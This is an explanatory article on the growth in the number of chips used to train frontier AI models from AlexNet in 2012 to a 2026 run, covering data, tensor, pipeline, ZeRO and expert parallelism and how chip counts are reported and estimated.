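# How many chips train one frontier AI model: growth from 2012 to 2026

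## What counts as a chip in a training run

Companies train the largest AI models on many specialized processors at once. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, on two graphics processors (GPUs) in five to six days (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012)). In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its training run, OpenAI's largest so far, used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, according to the company (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). By these figures, the number of chips in a run rose more than 50,000-fold in 14 years. The comparison is fair only if both figures measure the same thing, and many published chip numbers measure something else.

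A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring how wrong its outputs are, and adjusting the parameters slightly. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. Accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, are processors built to do huge amounts of both in parallel. A training run is one continuous effort to train one model. For language models, the term refers here to pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next word of a text, unless otherwise stated.

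Developers use many chips because training on one would take far too long. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Each of Meta's GPUs performed about 400 trillion operations a second (400 teraFLOP/s), so a single GPU would have needed about 3,000 years.

### One training step on four chips

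Four chips, each holding a full copy of the same model, can split a batch of 128 images, the batch size that Krizhevsky and colleagues used. A batch is the set of examples that the model works through before its parameters change. Each chip runs 32 of the images through its copy and compares the outputs with the right answers. It then works backwards through the network to compute a gradient, a list showing, for each parameter, how steeply the average error on those 32 images would rise if that parameter rose slightly.

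The four gradients differ because the images differ. Suppose that for one parameter the chips compute gradients of 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3. They then perform an all-reduce, which adds up the gradients and gives every chip the total, here 0.8. Dividing by four gives 0.2, the gradient a single chip would have computed from all 128 images, apart from rounding. Every chip then changes the parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the change is a tenth of the gradient, the parameter falls by 0.02 on all four chips. The copies are now identical again, and the training step is complete.

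In data parallelism, each copy of the model gets a different part of the batch, and the chips combine their gradients. Training is synchronous when all the chips finish a step before any of them begins the next, as in the Llama 3.1 run. The faster chips therefore have to wait for the slowest. If three chips need one second for their share and the fourth needs 1.3 seconds, the step takes 1.3 seconds.

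An all-reduce is easiest to picture as a ring. Each of the four chips cuts its gradient into quarters. In each of three rounds, every chip passes one quarter to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers to it. Each chip then holds the finished total for one quarter of the gradient, and three more rounds of passing give every chip all four quarters. Engineers call the two halves reduce-scatter and all-gather, and sometimes run them separately, as Meta did. In total, each chip sends six quarters, or one and a half gradients. With *n* chips the amount is 2(*n* − 1)/*n* gradients, so it never reaches two however large the ring. The number of rounds keeps growing, which is one reason big clusters need cleverer arrangements.

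Plain data parallelism requires each chip to have enough memory for the whole model. AlexNet was already too big for the 3 gigabytes on one of its GPUs, so its makers split its neurons evenly between two GPUs. Dividing one copy of a model among several chips is called model parallelism, and large runs combine it with data parallelism. In the main stage of the Llama 3.1 run, each copy, or replica, was spread over 128 GPUs, and 128 replicas shared each batch, for a total of 16,384 GPUs. In a technical paper, "128-way data parallelism" therefore refers to the number of replicas, which may be a small fraction of the number of chips.

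### Five different counts

The broadest figure is the number of chips a company can use. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that at the end of 2025 OpenAI could use computing capacity equal to 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI rents this capacity, mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and uses it to answer customers' requests as well as for research. Epoch AI based the estimate on the 1.9 gigawatts of power that OpenAI disclosed and the mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling.

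Another count is the number of chips at a site, meaning a data center or a group of adjacent ones. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, with Anthropic as the sole or main user. A training run confined to one site can't use more chips than the site has, but it may use far fewer, because a site may hold several clusters and run many jobs.

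A cluster is a set of accelerators joined by a network fast enough for one job to use them all, but a job may use only some of them. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 had 24,576 GPUs in eight blocks of 3,072, and the Llama Team used at most two thirds of them for pretraining. On Google's TPUs, a job can be smaller or larger than a pod. A v5p pod holds 8,960 chips, according to Google Cloud's *TPU v5p* documentation. The largest job that stays on the pod's own fast links can use 6,144 of those, but a customer can also join several such groups and train on up to 18,432 chips, about two pods' worth.

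The fourth number is the peak, the most accelerators working on one run at the same time. The fifth is the average, the run's total chip-hours divided by its length in hours. The two differ whenever a run changes size. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B in configurations of 8,192 and 16,384 GPUs. A run that spent 20 days at the smaller size and 40 days at the larger would have a peak of 16,384 and an average of about 13,650.

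From here on, "chip count" means the peak number of chips in a run. Developers disclose the peak more often than chip-hours, and it determines how many processors a network has to synchronize. But it doesn't show whether a run stayed at that size for a week or for three months. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". His statement is about one run rather than a site or a fleet, and it most naturally describes a peak, but it doesn't include how many days the run stayed at that size.

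### Cores, dies, equivalents and racks

Even a number that clearly belongs to one run can be off by a factor of two or more if the unit is wrong. Google's TPUs are the oldest source of this error. Each v4 chip contains two processing units called TensorCores, and Google names groups of chips by the number of cores, so the configuration "v4-4096" has 2,048 chips (Google Cloud, *TPU v4*). Each newer Ironwood chip consists of two smaller pieces of silicon that software lists as separate devices, so a machine with four chips appears to have eight (Google Cloud, *TPU7x (Ironwood)*). Anyone who takes a chip count from a program's log rather than a hardware description can double it without noticing.

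Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs also have two pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package. Nvidia describes the pair as "a unified single GPU", and here each package counts as one chip. In 2025 Nvidia planned to count dies instead, starting with its next generation, Rubin, so a rack with 72 packages would be called NVL144. SemiAnalysis criticized the plan in *jensen math changes every year*, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, apologized on stage for the switch, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU*. But in 2026 Nvidia was still calling Rubin racks NVL72. Articles from the months in between may therefore list twice as many GPUs for the same rack.

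Old and new chips do very different amounts of work, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total rated speed. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is 1,979 teraFLOP/s for the H100. By that measure, a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system, part of the Blackwell generation, equals 2.53 H100s, and a Trainium2 chip equals about two thirds of one. The 700,000 chips at Project Rainier therefore count as 470,000 H100-equivalents, and 100,000 GB200 GPUs count as 253,000.

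The conversion to H100-equivalents depends on the kind of arithmetic. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, whereas Google rates its v4 TPU at 275 teraFLOP/s for both. The TPU therefore counts as 0.14 of an H100 in 8-bit and about 0.28 in 16-bit. Llama 3.1 was trained in 16-bit. H100-equivalents are the right unit for comparing computing power, but not for counting how many machines had to work together, because a network has to connect physical chips.

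Finally, racks can be confused with chips, as Astra's launch shows. Huang congratulated OpenAI in a post on X that described the model as "trained on ~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72". Fox Business quotes the post in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*. There is no noun after "NVLink72", so the figure could refer to GPUs or racks. PC Gamer wrote "server racks" in *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), although its headline refers to GPUs. According to Nvidia, each rack holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, so 100,000 racks would contain 7.2 million.

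The Next Web considered both readings in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) and judged that Huang almost certainly meant GPUs, which would fill about 1,400 racks. Epoch AI's figures rule out the other reading. At 2.53 H100-equivalents each, 7.2 million GB200 GPUs would equal about 18 million H100s, but Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold only a little over 13 million H100-equivalents to all its customers by the end of 2025. The 7.2 million GPUs would also draw about 15 gigawatts, roughly eight times the power OpenAI had disclosed for everything it ran at the end of 2025. Huang's next figure, "400K GPUs coming online next," also suggests that he meant GPUs, because 400,000 would be a small addition to 7.2 million.

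Brockman's figure of more than 100,000 could also be misread as a count of Grace Blackwell modules, each of which joins one Grace processor, a conventional CPU, to two Blackwell GPUs. A hundred thousand modules would contain 200,000 GPUs. The figure does not strictly rule that out, since 200,000 is also more than 100,000, but a company using 200,000 GPUs would hardly have announced the smaller number.

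### Estimating a count that nobody has disclosed

For many leading models the developer publishes no chip count at all. An outsider can still estimate it from the amount of work done:

*N* = *C* / (*P* × *u* × *t*)

*C* is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, and *P* is the rated peak speed of one chip. The utilization, *u*, is the share of that speed that goes into training the model, and *t* is the training time in seconds. The denominator is the number of operations one chip completes during the run, so dividing *C* by it gives the number of chips.

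*C* often has to be estimated. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ operations, very close to Meta's own figure. For a closed model, outsiders may have to guess both numbers, and any error in *C* carries over directly to *N*.

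Llama 3.1 is a good example for the formula because Meta published most of the terms. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 16,384 GPUs running at 400 teraFLOP/s each, a utilization of 41%, which implies a peak of about 976 teraFLOP/s. Together the GPUs completed 6.55 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and at that rate 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations take 67 days. With 67 days and 41% utilization, the formula gives 16,400 chips. This shows that the figures are consistent but doesn't test them independently, since the 67 days was calculated from the same figures. The real run must have lasted longer, because part of it used half as many GPUs and hardware faults interrupted it.

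An outsider would have had to guess the duration and the utilization. The table gives the chip counts for various guesses, with the other terms held at Meta's values.

| Assumed training time | Utilization 30% | Utilization 41% | Utilization 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 30,100 | 22,000 | 18,000 |
| 67 days | 22,400 | 16,400 | 13,500 |
| 90 days | 16,700 | 12,200 | 10,000 |

These guesses are all plausible, but the chip counts they produce span a factor of three. The count is inversely proportional to each input, so assuming a duration twice too long halves it. Two errors can also cancel. Assuming 90 days and 30% gets both inputs wrong but gives a count within 2% of the true number, so a close match doesn't prove that the inputs were right. A factor of three matters little in a history that runs from two chips to 100,000, but it is far too large an error for ranking two runs from the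 same year.

The peak speed has to match the arithmetic precision that the run used. Using the H100's 8-bit speed instead of its 16-bit speed, with utilization still at 41%, would lower the estimate for Llama to about 8,100 chips. The time *t* should include only time in which the run made lasting progress. If a run spans 75 calendar days but loses a tenth of them to breakdowns, its effective training time is 90%, so *t* is 67.5 days. Using all 75 days would lower the estimate to about 14,700 chips.

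Even with perfect inputs, the formula would give only the average number of chips in use. For the run that spent 20 days on 8,192 GPUs and 40 days on 16,384, that average is about 13,650, a sixth below the peak.

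## From two GPUs to several hundred, 2012 to 2018

AlexNet needed a second GPU for memory rather than speed. Krizhevsky and colleagues had 1.2 million labeled photographs, enough to train a network too large for one GTX 580 card. Each card held half of the neurons, and the two exchanged results only at certain layers to limit the traffic between them. A neuron in the third layer took input from the whole second layer, but one in the fourth layer took input only from the half of the third layer on its own card. The split network's error rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than that of a network about half as wide trained on a single GPU. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected further gains from faster GPUs and more data, and did not mention using more GPUs.

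### Thousands of CPU cores against a dozen GPUs

In the same year, Google was training networks on large clusters of conventional computers, using software called DistBelief that Dean, Corrado and colleagues describe in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*. DistBelief could divide one copy of a model among many machines, but the gains were modest. A speech model with 42 million parameters ran fastest on eight machines, where it was only 2.2 times faster than on one. With more machines it slowed down, because the added network traffic took more time than the extra processors saved. An image model with 1.7 billion parameters ran 12 times faster on 81 machines than on one. To use more machines, Google ran many copies of a model at once, which let a single training run use tens of thousands of CPU cores.

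In DistBelief's best-known experiment, Google trained a network of about a billion parameters on unlabeled images from YouTube until some of its neurons responded to faces or cats. Training took a few days on 16,000 cores in 1,000 machines. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar result with three servers, each holding four GTX 680 GPUs. That network had 1.8 billion parameters, and its best neuron told faces from other images with 88% accuracy, compared with 65% for guessing.

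The Register (2013), citing Wired, put the cost of Google's machines at about $1 million and that of the GPU system at about $20,000. The lower figure probably covers only the three servers, because if it covered the full cluster of 16, each server would have cost $1,250, including four GPUs.

With all 16 servers, or 64 GPUs, the group could train a network of 11.2 billion parameters in about three days. The larger network's best neurons did slightly worse on the test than the smaller network's, scoring 86.5% on faces compared with 88.2%, and 69.4% on cats compared with 73.0%. By 2013, researchers could use 64 GPUs to train one model but didn't yet know how to get a better model by doing so.

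The main obstacle to using more GPUs was the network between the servers. A gradient for 250 million parameters takes up a gigabyte, and Coates and colleagues calculated that sending it over the usual Ethernet of the time would take at least eight seconds. A GPU needed only milliseconds per image to compute it. They bought InfiniBand, a much faster network from supercomputing, and used only model parallelism. Each GPU handled one region of every image and the neurons that took input from that region, so the GPUs mostly exchanged the edges of their regions rather than whole gradients.

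### Stale gradients

DistBelief trained its many copies of the model asynchronously. Machines called parameter servers held the current parameters, each storing a part. Each copy of the model fetched the parameters, computed a gradient on its own share of the data, sent the gradient back, and started again without waiting for the others. The servers applied each gradient as it arrived. This suited clusters of a thousand shared machines because if one machine broke down, the other copies carried on, whereas in synchronous training everything would have stopped.

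The drawback is that gradients go out of date. Suppose 40 workers run at the same speed. After one worker fetches the parameters, the other 39 each send in a gradient before its own arrives. The servers then apply its gradient to parameters that have changed 39 times since it fetched them. Engineers call such a gradient stale and measure its staleness by the number of updates in between. Dean and colleagues acknowledged that the method had "little theoretical grounding" but found that it worked very well in practice.

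Chen, Pan and colleagues (2016) measured the problem in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, using an image network with 40 workers. Average staleness was 39 updates in the bottom layer, as expected from the simple argument, but only 14.5 in the top layer. A worker reads parameters from the bottom layer up and computes gradients from the top layer down, so the time between reading a layer's parameters and sending their gradients is longest for the bottom layer.

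Chen and colleagues measured the harm by training a small network to recognize handwritten digits with deliberately old gradients. The error rate rose from 0.36% with fresh gradients to 0.47% with an average staleness of 20 updates and 0.79% with 50. Above about 15 updates, training also became unstable, and some runs had to start over. Staleness grows with the number of workers, so asynchronous training gets worse as a cluster grows.

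Synchronous training removes staleness, but each step must again wait for the slowest worker. In a test with 100 workers, the 98th gradient arrived within two seconds in 80% of steps, but the last one did so in only 30%. The longest wait was 310 seconds. Chen and colleagues therefore added a few backup workers. They estimated that training on 100 machines would be fastest if the servers updated the parameters as soon as any 96 gradients had arrived and discarded the last four.

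In a direct comparison, synchronous training with backups was about 0.5 percentage points more accurate than asynchronous training with the same number of workers. With 53 workers it was three hours slower, but it was six hours faster with 106 and 18 hours faster with 212. The faster training with more workers matters more than the gain in accuracy, because speed on large clusters had been the usual argument for asynchronous training.

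There were also compromises, such as a method described in the survey *Communication-Efficient Distributed Deep Learning* (2020) that lets fast workers run ahead of slow ones, but only by a fixed number of steps. Synchronous training was also predictable, because without backup workers it does the same calculation as a single machine with a bigger batch. It was common by 2017, according to *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017).

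### ImageNet in one hour

A GPU works efficiently only if it has enough images to process in each step, so adding GPUs normally means enlarging the batch. That was a separate problem, because a network trained with larger batches gets through the training data in fewer steps, and each step has to achieve more.

Goyal and colleagues at Facebook studied this by training ResNet-50, an image network of about 25 million parameters, on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Their baseline used eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, each processing 32 images per step, for a batch of 256. Ninety passes through the data took 29 hours and about 450,000 steps, and the trained network misclassified 23.60% of the test images. With 256 GPUs and still 32 images on each, the batch grew to 8,192 and the number of steps fell to about 14,000.

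Their main remedy was to change the learning rate, the number that multiplies the gradient to give the change in each parameter. The linear scaling rule is that when the batch becomes *k* times larger, the learning rate should too. Suppose a network with parameters *w* takes *k* small steps at learning rate *η*, with gradients *g*₁ to *g*ₖ. It ends at

*w* − *η*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ)

One large step on the same images uses the average of the gradients, at some other learning rate *η′*, and ends at

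*w* − *η′*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ)/*k*

If the gradients barely change during the small steps, the two results agree when *η′* = *kη*. Here *k* was 32, so the rule raised the learning rate from 0.1 to 3.2.

The assumption fails at the start of training, when the network is changing quickly. Goyal and colleagues therefore used a warmup, raising the learning rate steadily from 0.1 to 3.2 over the first five passes through the data. The table gives the error rates for this and several alternatives, all with a batch size of 8,192.

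| Learning rate | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout warmup and after it | 41.67% |
| Raised by the square root of 32 instead of 32 | 26.22% |
| 0.1 for five passes, then a jump to 3.2 | 25.88% |
| 3.2 from the start | 24.84% |
| Steady rise from 0.1 to 3.2 over five passes | 23.74% |

The last result is within 0.14 points of the baseline, about the size of the random variation between runs. Training took one hour. It ran 29 times faster with 32 times as many GPUs, an efficiency of about 90%.

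With this method, error was stable for batches of 64 to 8,192 images but rose to 24.79% at 16,384, and training failed above 65,536. The group did not have enough GPUs for the largest batches, so it simulated them on one server by adding up the gradients of many small batches before each update. The loss of accuracy therefore came from the batch size, not from a slow network or faulty machines. Using a dataset five times larger did not noticeably change the limit. Later researchers studied a related threshold, the critical batch size, beyond which a larger batch saves few additional training steps.

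Other groups soon reached batch sizes above 8,192 by adjusting the training method. In *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, Akiba and Suzuki (2017) trained ResNet-50 in 15 minutes on 1,024 P100s with a batch of about 32,000. Their network's accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 76.3% for Facebook's one-hour run. These runs were meant to show how fast a standard network could be trained, not to build a bigger one. The eight-GPU baseline took 232 chip-hours, and the runs on 256 and 1,024 GPUs took about 256 each. AlexNet had taken between 240 and 288, on much slower chips. The number of GPUs had risen 500-fold since 2012, but researchers had used the extra chips almost entirely to finish training sooner.

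### Moving the gradients

Training on 256 GPUs also required exchanging gradients quickly. ResNet-50's gradient is 100 megabytes. If 32 servers each sent it to a single parameter server, that machine would have to receive 3.2 gigabytes in every step and send as much back. Spreading the parameters over many servers reduces the load on each, but an all-reduce needs no central servers.

Facebook first summed the gradients from the eight GPUs inside each server, which left 32 servers to exchange the results. With *n* = 32, the ring formula 2(*n* − 1)/*n* gives 1.94, so each server had to send 1.94 times the size of the gradient, or 194 megabytes.

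The ring needs 62 rounds for 32 servers, and every round adds a delay. Facebook found another pattern, called halving and doubling, to be three times faster. In the first round the servers pair up, and each sends half of its gradient to its partner, which adds it to its own numbers. The servers then change partners every round, sending a quarter of the gradient, then an eighth, and so on. After five rounds each server has the finished total for 1/32 of the gradient, and five more rounds in reverse order give every server the whole. Each server sends 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32, or 31/32, of a gradient in the first five rounds and the same amount in the last five. The total is 1.94 gradients, the same as in the ring, but it is sent in 10 rounds instead of 62.

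Facebook also avoided most of the remaining delay by sending gradients while the GPUs were still computing others. A network computes its gradients from the last layer back to the first, so the servers can start sending the last layer's gradient while the GPUs work on earlier layers. This backward pass took 120 milliseconds, and sending all the gradients in that time required about 15 gigabits a second. The servers had 50-gigabit Ethernet cards, so Facebook did not need the InfiniBand that the Stanford group had bought four years earlier. In timing tests with up to 352 GPUs, a step took only 12% longer than on a single server with eight.

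### Eight hundred GPUs and 5,000 TPUs

Some of the highest chip counts of these years come from training many separate networks rather than one model. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used 800 GPUs at Google to search for good network designs automatically. A small network, the controller, proposed the designs. Each GPU trained one design at a time on a set of small images, and the design's accuracy served as the reward for improving the controller. The search covered 12,800 designs, an average of 16 per GPU.

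The 800 GPUs were thus training 800 separate models. They never had to combine gradients for one large network, and the updates to the shared controller were asynchronous, so a slow GPU held up few of the others. The length of the search is uncertain. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) gives three to four weeks, while a later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives two. *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* (Rahman, 2024) nevertheless uses the search as the starting point of Epoch AI's trend in chip counts.

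AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, used even more chips. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 5,000 first-generation TPUs and 64 second-generation ones. The first-generation chips only played games, using the latest version of the network to choose moves, while the second-generation chips trained the network on positions from those games, 4,096 at a time. Because the games were independent, a chip that was slow to finish one did not delay the others.

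The smaller number is uncertain. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the journal version by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, gives 16 second-generation TPUs instead of 64. Both versions report 300,000 training steps in about four hours for chess, which suggests that they count the same hardware in different units. Google mounted second-generation TPUs four to a board, so 16 boards would hold 64 chips. If so, AlphaZero used 5,064 chips in all, but only 64 trained the network, a quarter as many as Facebook had used for ResNet-50 earlier that year.

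## Splitting one model across thousands of chips, 2018 to 2022

When Akiba and Suzuki trained ResNet-50 on 1,024 GPUs in 2017, each GPU held a full copy of the network, which has only about 25 million parameters. Language models then grew from 1.5 billion parameters in OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 175 billion in its GPT-3 in 2020 and 540 billion in Google's PaLM in 2022. A single chip could not hold GPT-3 or PaLM, so engineers had to divide each copy of the model among many chips.

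### Sixteen bytes per parameter

A parameter stored as a 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so GPT-2's parameters fill only 3 gigabytes. Yet the usual software could not train GPT-2 on a GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, listed what fills the rest. In mixed-precision training, a chip does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but keeps a 32-bit copy of each parameter so that small changes don't vanish in rounding. Adam, the usual method for updating the parameters, also keeps two running averages for each one, of its gradient and of the gradient's square. The total per parameter is

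2 (parameter) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (32-bit copy) + 4 + 4 (averages) = 16 bytes

At 16 bytes each, GPT-2's parameters need 24 gigabytes and GPT-3's need 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill 88 of the 32-gigabyte V100 GPUs that Nvidia sold at the time. The number of bytes per parameter varies with the software. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, counted 20 because they also kept a 32-bit copy of each gradient, so their 530-billion-parameter model needed more than 10 terabytes.

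Chips also have to store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, until the backward pass uses them. For GPT-2, a batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each produces 60 gigabytes of activations. A chip can discard most of them and recompute them during the backward pass, which cuts storage to about 8 gigabytes but adds a third to the arithmetic. Nearly all the large runs of this period did this.

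### Tensor parallelism: dividing each layer

The language models described here are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward block multiplies its input *X* by a large matrix *A*, applies a nonlinear function called GeLU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix *B*. Tensor parallelism divides these matrices among several chips. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simple way to do this on Nvidia GPUs.

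Suppose two GPUs share a feed-forward block. One takes the left half of *A*'s columns, *A*₁, and the top half of *B*'s rows, *B*₁. The other takes the remaining halves, *A*₂ and *B*₂. Both receive all of *X*, and the output of the block is

GeLU(*XA*₁)*B*₁ + GeLU(*XA*₂)*B*₂

Each GPU computes one of the two terms, and a single all-reduce adds them. Cutting *A* by rows would force the GPUs to exchange results in the middle of the block as well, because each GPU would have only part of each sum that goes into GeLU, and GeLU of a sum is not the sum of the GeLUs. The attention block is easier to divide because it consists of many independent units called heads, and each GPU can take some of them.

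Every layer therefore needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, plus two more if the GPUs recompute activations. The GPUs have to wait for each all-reduce to finish before continuing. Shoeybi and colleagues trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters this way on 512 V100s. Each group of eight GPUs held one copy of the model, and the 64 copies split each batch. Each GPU ran at 76% of the speed that a single GPU reached on a smaller model.

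The method worked much worse between servers. Rajbhandari and colleagues used the same software to split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers with 16 V100s each. Each GPU ran at about 5 teraFLOP/s, less than 5% of its rated speed.

### Pipeline parallelism: dividing the stack

Pipeline parallelism leaves the layers whole and gives each chip a consecutive group of them, called a stage. Each chip then only has to send the activations at the end of its stage to the next chip, and later send gradients back to the previous one. But the second stage can't start until the first has finished, so if the whole batch moves through in one piece, only one chip works at a time.

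Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, reduced the waiting by cutting each batch into micro-batches. While the second chip works on the first micro-batch, the first chip starts on the second. With *p* stages and *m* micro-batches, the last stage waits *p* − 1 turns for its first micro-batch and then works for *m* turns. Every stage is busy for *m* of the *m* + *p* − 1 turns, and the backward pass follows the same pattern in reverse, so the idle fraction is

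(*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1)

The chips in a four-stage pipeline are idle 75% of the time with one micro-batch, 43% with four and 16% with 16. They add up the gradients from all the micro-batches before changing any parameters, so the result is the same as without a pipeline, but the pipeline has to empty and refill at every step.

With eight stages and 32 micro-batches, the formula gives 18% idle time. Huang and colleagues were therefore generous to describe idle time as almost negligible once there are at least four times as many micro-batches as stages. They attributed this partly to chips being able to recompute activations while they wait. In their test with 32 micro-batches, a transformer ran 3.5 times faster with eight stages than with two, close to the 3.4 that the formula predicts and short of the ideal 4.

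The big advantage of pipelines is that they don't need a fast network. On GPUs without fast links between them, the same fourfold increase in stages still made a transformer train 3.3 times faster.

GPipe ran all the forward passes before any backward pass, so it had to store activations for every micro-batch. Later schedules had each chip alternate between forward and backward passes, which meant it never stored activations for more than *p* micro-batches, where *p* is the number of pipeline stages. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues also gave each GPU several separate groups of layers instead of one (*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, 2021). With two groups per GPU, the pipeline fills and empties in half the time, but the GPUs send twice as much data. The change raised training speed by up to about 10%.

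### ZeRO: dividing the stored numbers

In plain data parallelism, 64 GPUs store 64 identical copies of the parameters, gradients and Adam averages. ZeRO, which Rajbhandari and colleagues developed at Microsoft, removes the duplicates. Each GPU still runs its own examples through every layer, but it permanently stores only a share, or shard, of these values.

The simplest form of ZeRO shards the 32-bit copy and the two averages, the 12 bytes per parameter that only the update needs. After the backward pass, a reduce-scatter gives each GPU the total gradient for its own 64th of the parameters. The GPU updates that 64th, and an all-gather sends the new values to all the other GPUs. Since an all-reduce consists of the same two operations, the GPUs send no more data than before.

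The GPUs can also discard the gradients outside their own shards. Finally, they can shard the parameters, fetching each layer's parameters just before using them and deleting them afterwards. They have to do this in both the forward and backward passes, which increases traffic by half. The table shows the effect for a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs.

| What the GPUs shard | Memory per GPU | Data sent, relative to plain data parallelism |
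|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 GB | 1 |
| 32-bit copy and averages | 31.4 GB | 1 |
| Gradients as well | 16.6 GB | 1 |
| Parameters as well | 1.9 GB | 1.5 |

With full sharding on 1,024 GPUs, a trillion-parameter model would need only about 16 gigabytes on each. Memory would no longer limit model size, but the limits of data parallelism would remain. Each GPU needs at least one text of its own in every step, and it has to exchange data for the entire model however little work it does on that text.

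Narayanan and colleagues measured the effects on A100s, the successors to the V100. They kept the batch size at 1,536 texts and estimated how long it would take to train a model the size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens.

| GPUs | Full sharding alone | Tensor and pipeline parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 90 days | 84 days |
| 768 | 74 days | 43 days |
| 1,536 | 74 days | 23 days |

With full sharding alone, doubling the number of GPUs from 768 to 1,536 saved no time. The test was somewhat unfavorable to ZeRO, because Narayanan and colleagues did not combine it with tensor parallelism, as engineers can. They were also promoting the rival method. Still, the run had clearly reached a limit, and the 384-GPU results show that ZeRO is competitive on smaller clusters.

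### Expert parallelism: dividing specialized layers

In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a translation model with 600 billion parameters by dividing it in another way. They replaced every second feed-forward block with a large set of alternative blocks, called experts. A small network called the gate picks at most two experts for each token. Different chips hold different experts, while every chip has a copy of all the other layers.

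At each of these expert layers, each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts and receives the results. The backward pass repeats the exchange. Any chip may need to send tokens to any other, and if the gate sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold them become overloaded while the rest wait.

GShard therefore limits how many tokens each expert processes. If each of a million tokens goes to two of 1,000 experts, an even share is 2,000 tokens per expert. A token whose two experts are both full skips the layer. Training also penalizes the gate for distributing tokens unevenly.

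Each token uses only two experts, so adding more experts makes the model bigger with little extra arithmetic. The 600-billion-parameter model took four days to train, while an ordinary model of 2.3 billion parameters took six weeks on the same hardware and translated less well.

Lepikhin and colleagues describe that hardware inconsistently, as 2,048 TPU v3 "accelerators", "devices" and "cores". "Cores" is correct, because they report a total of 22 core-years, and 2,048 cores running for four days come to 22.4. A TPU v3 chip has two cores, so the run used 1,024 chips. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) list the same number in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*.

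Google's Switch Transformer, with 1.5 trillion parameters, also used 1,024 chips. Expert parallelism raised the number of parameters far more than the number of chips.

### A layout for 3,072 GPUs

Large runs combine several of these methods. Suppose a company wants to train a model the size of GPT-3, with 96 layers, on 3,072 A100s in servers of eight. It could use 8-way tensor parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 48-way data parallelism, since 8 × 8 × 48 = 3,072.

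Each server holds 12 layers, and its eight GPUs split every layer between them. Eight servers in sequence hold all 96 layers, so one replica of the model occupies 64 GPUs, and there are 48 replicas. The 2.8 terabytes of parameters, gradients and Adam data come to 44 gigabytes per GPU, which fits in an 80-gigabyte A100 but not in a V100.

If the batch is 1,536 texts of 2,048 tokens each, every replica receives 32 texts and can process them as 32 micro-batches. The table shows what one GPU in the middle of the pipeline would send during a step, assuming 16-bit numbers and recomputed activations.

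| | Tensor (8) | Pipeline (8) | Data (48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides | Each layer | The stack of layers | The batch |
| Sends | Partial results within a layer | Activations and their gradients between stages | Gradients of the parameters |
| How often | Six all-reduces per layer for every micro-batch | Twice for every micro-batch | One all-reduce per step |
| Amount per step | 203 GB | 3.2 GB | 10.7 GB |

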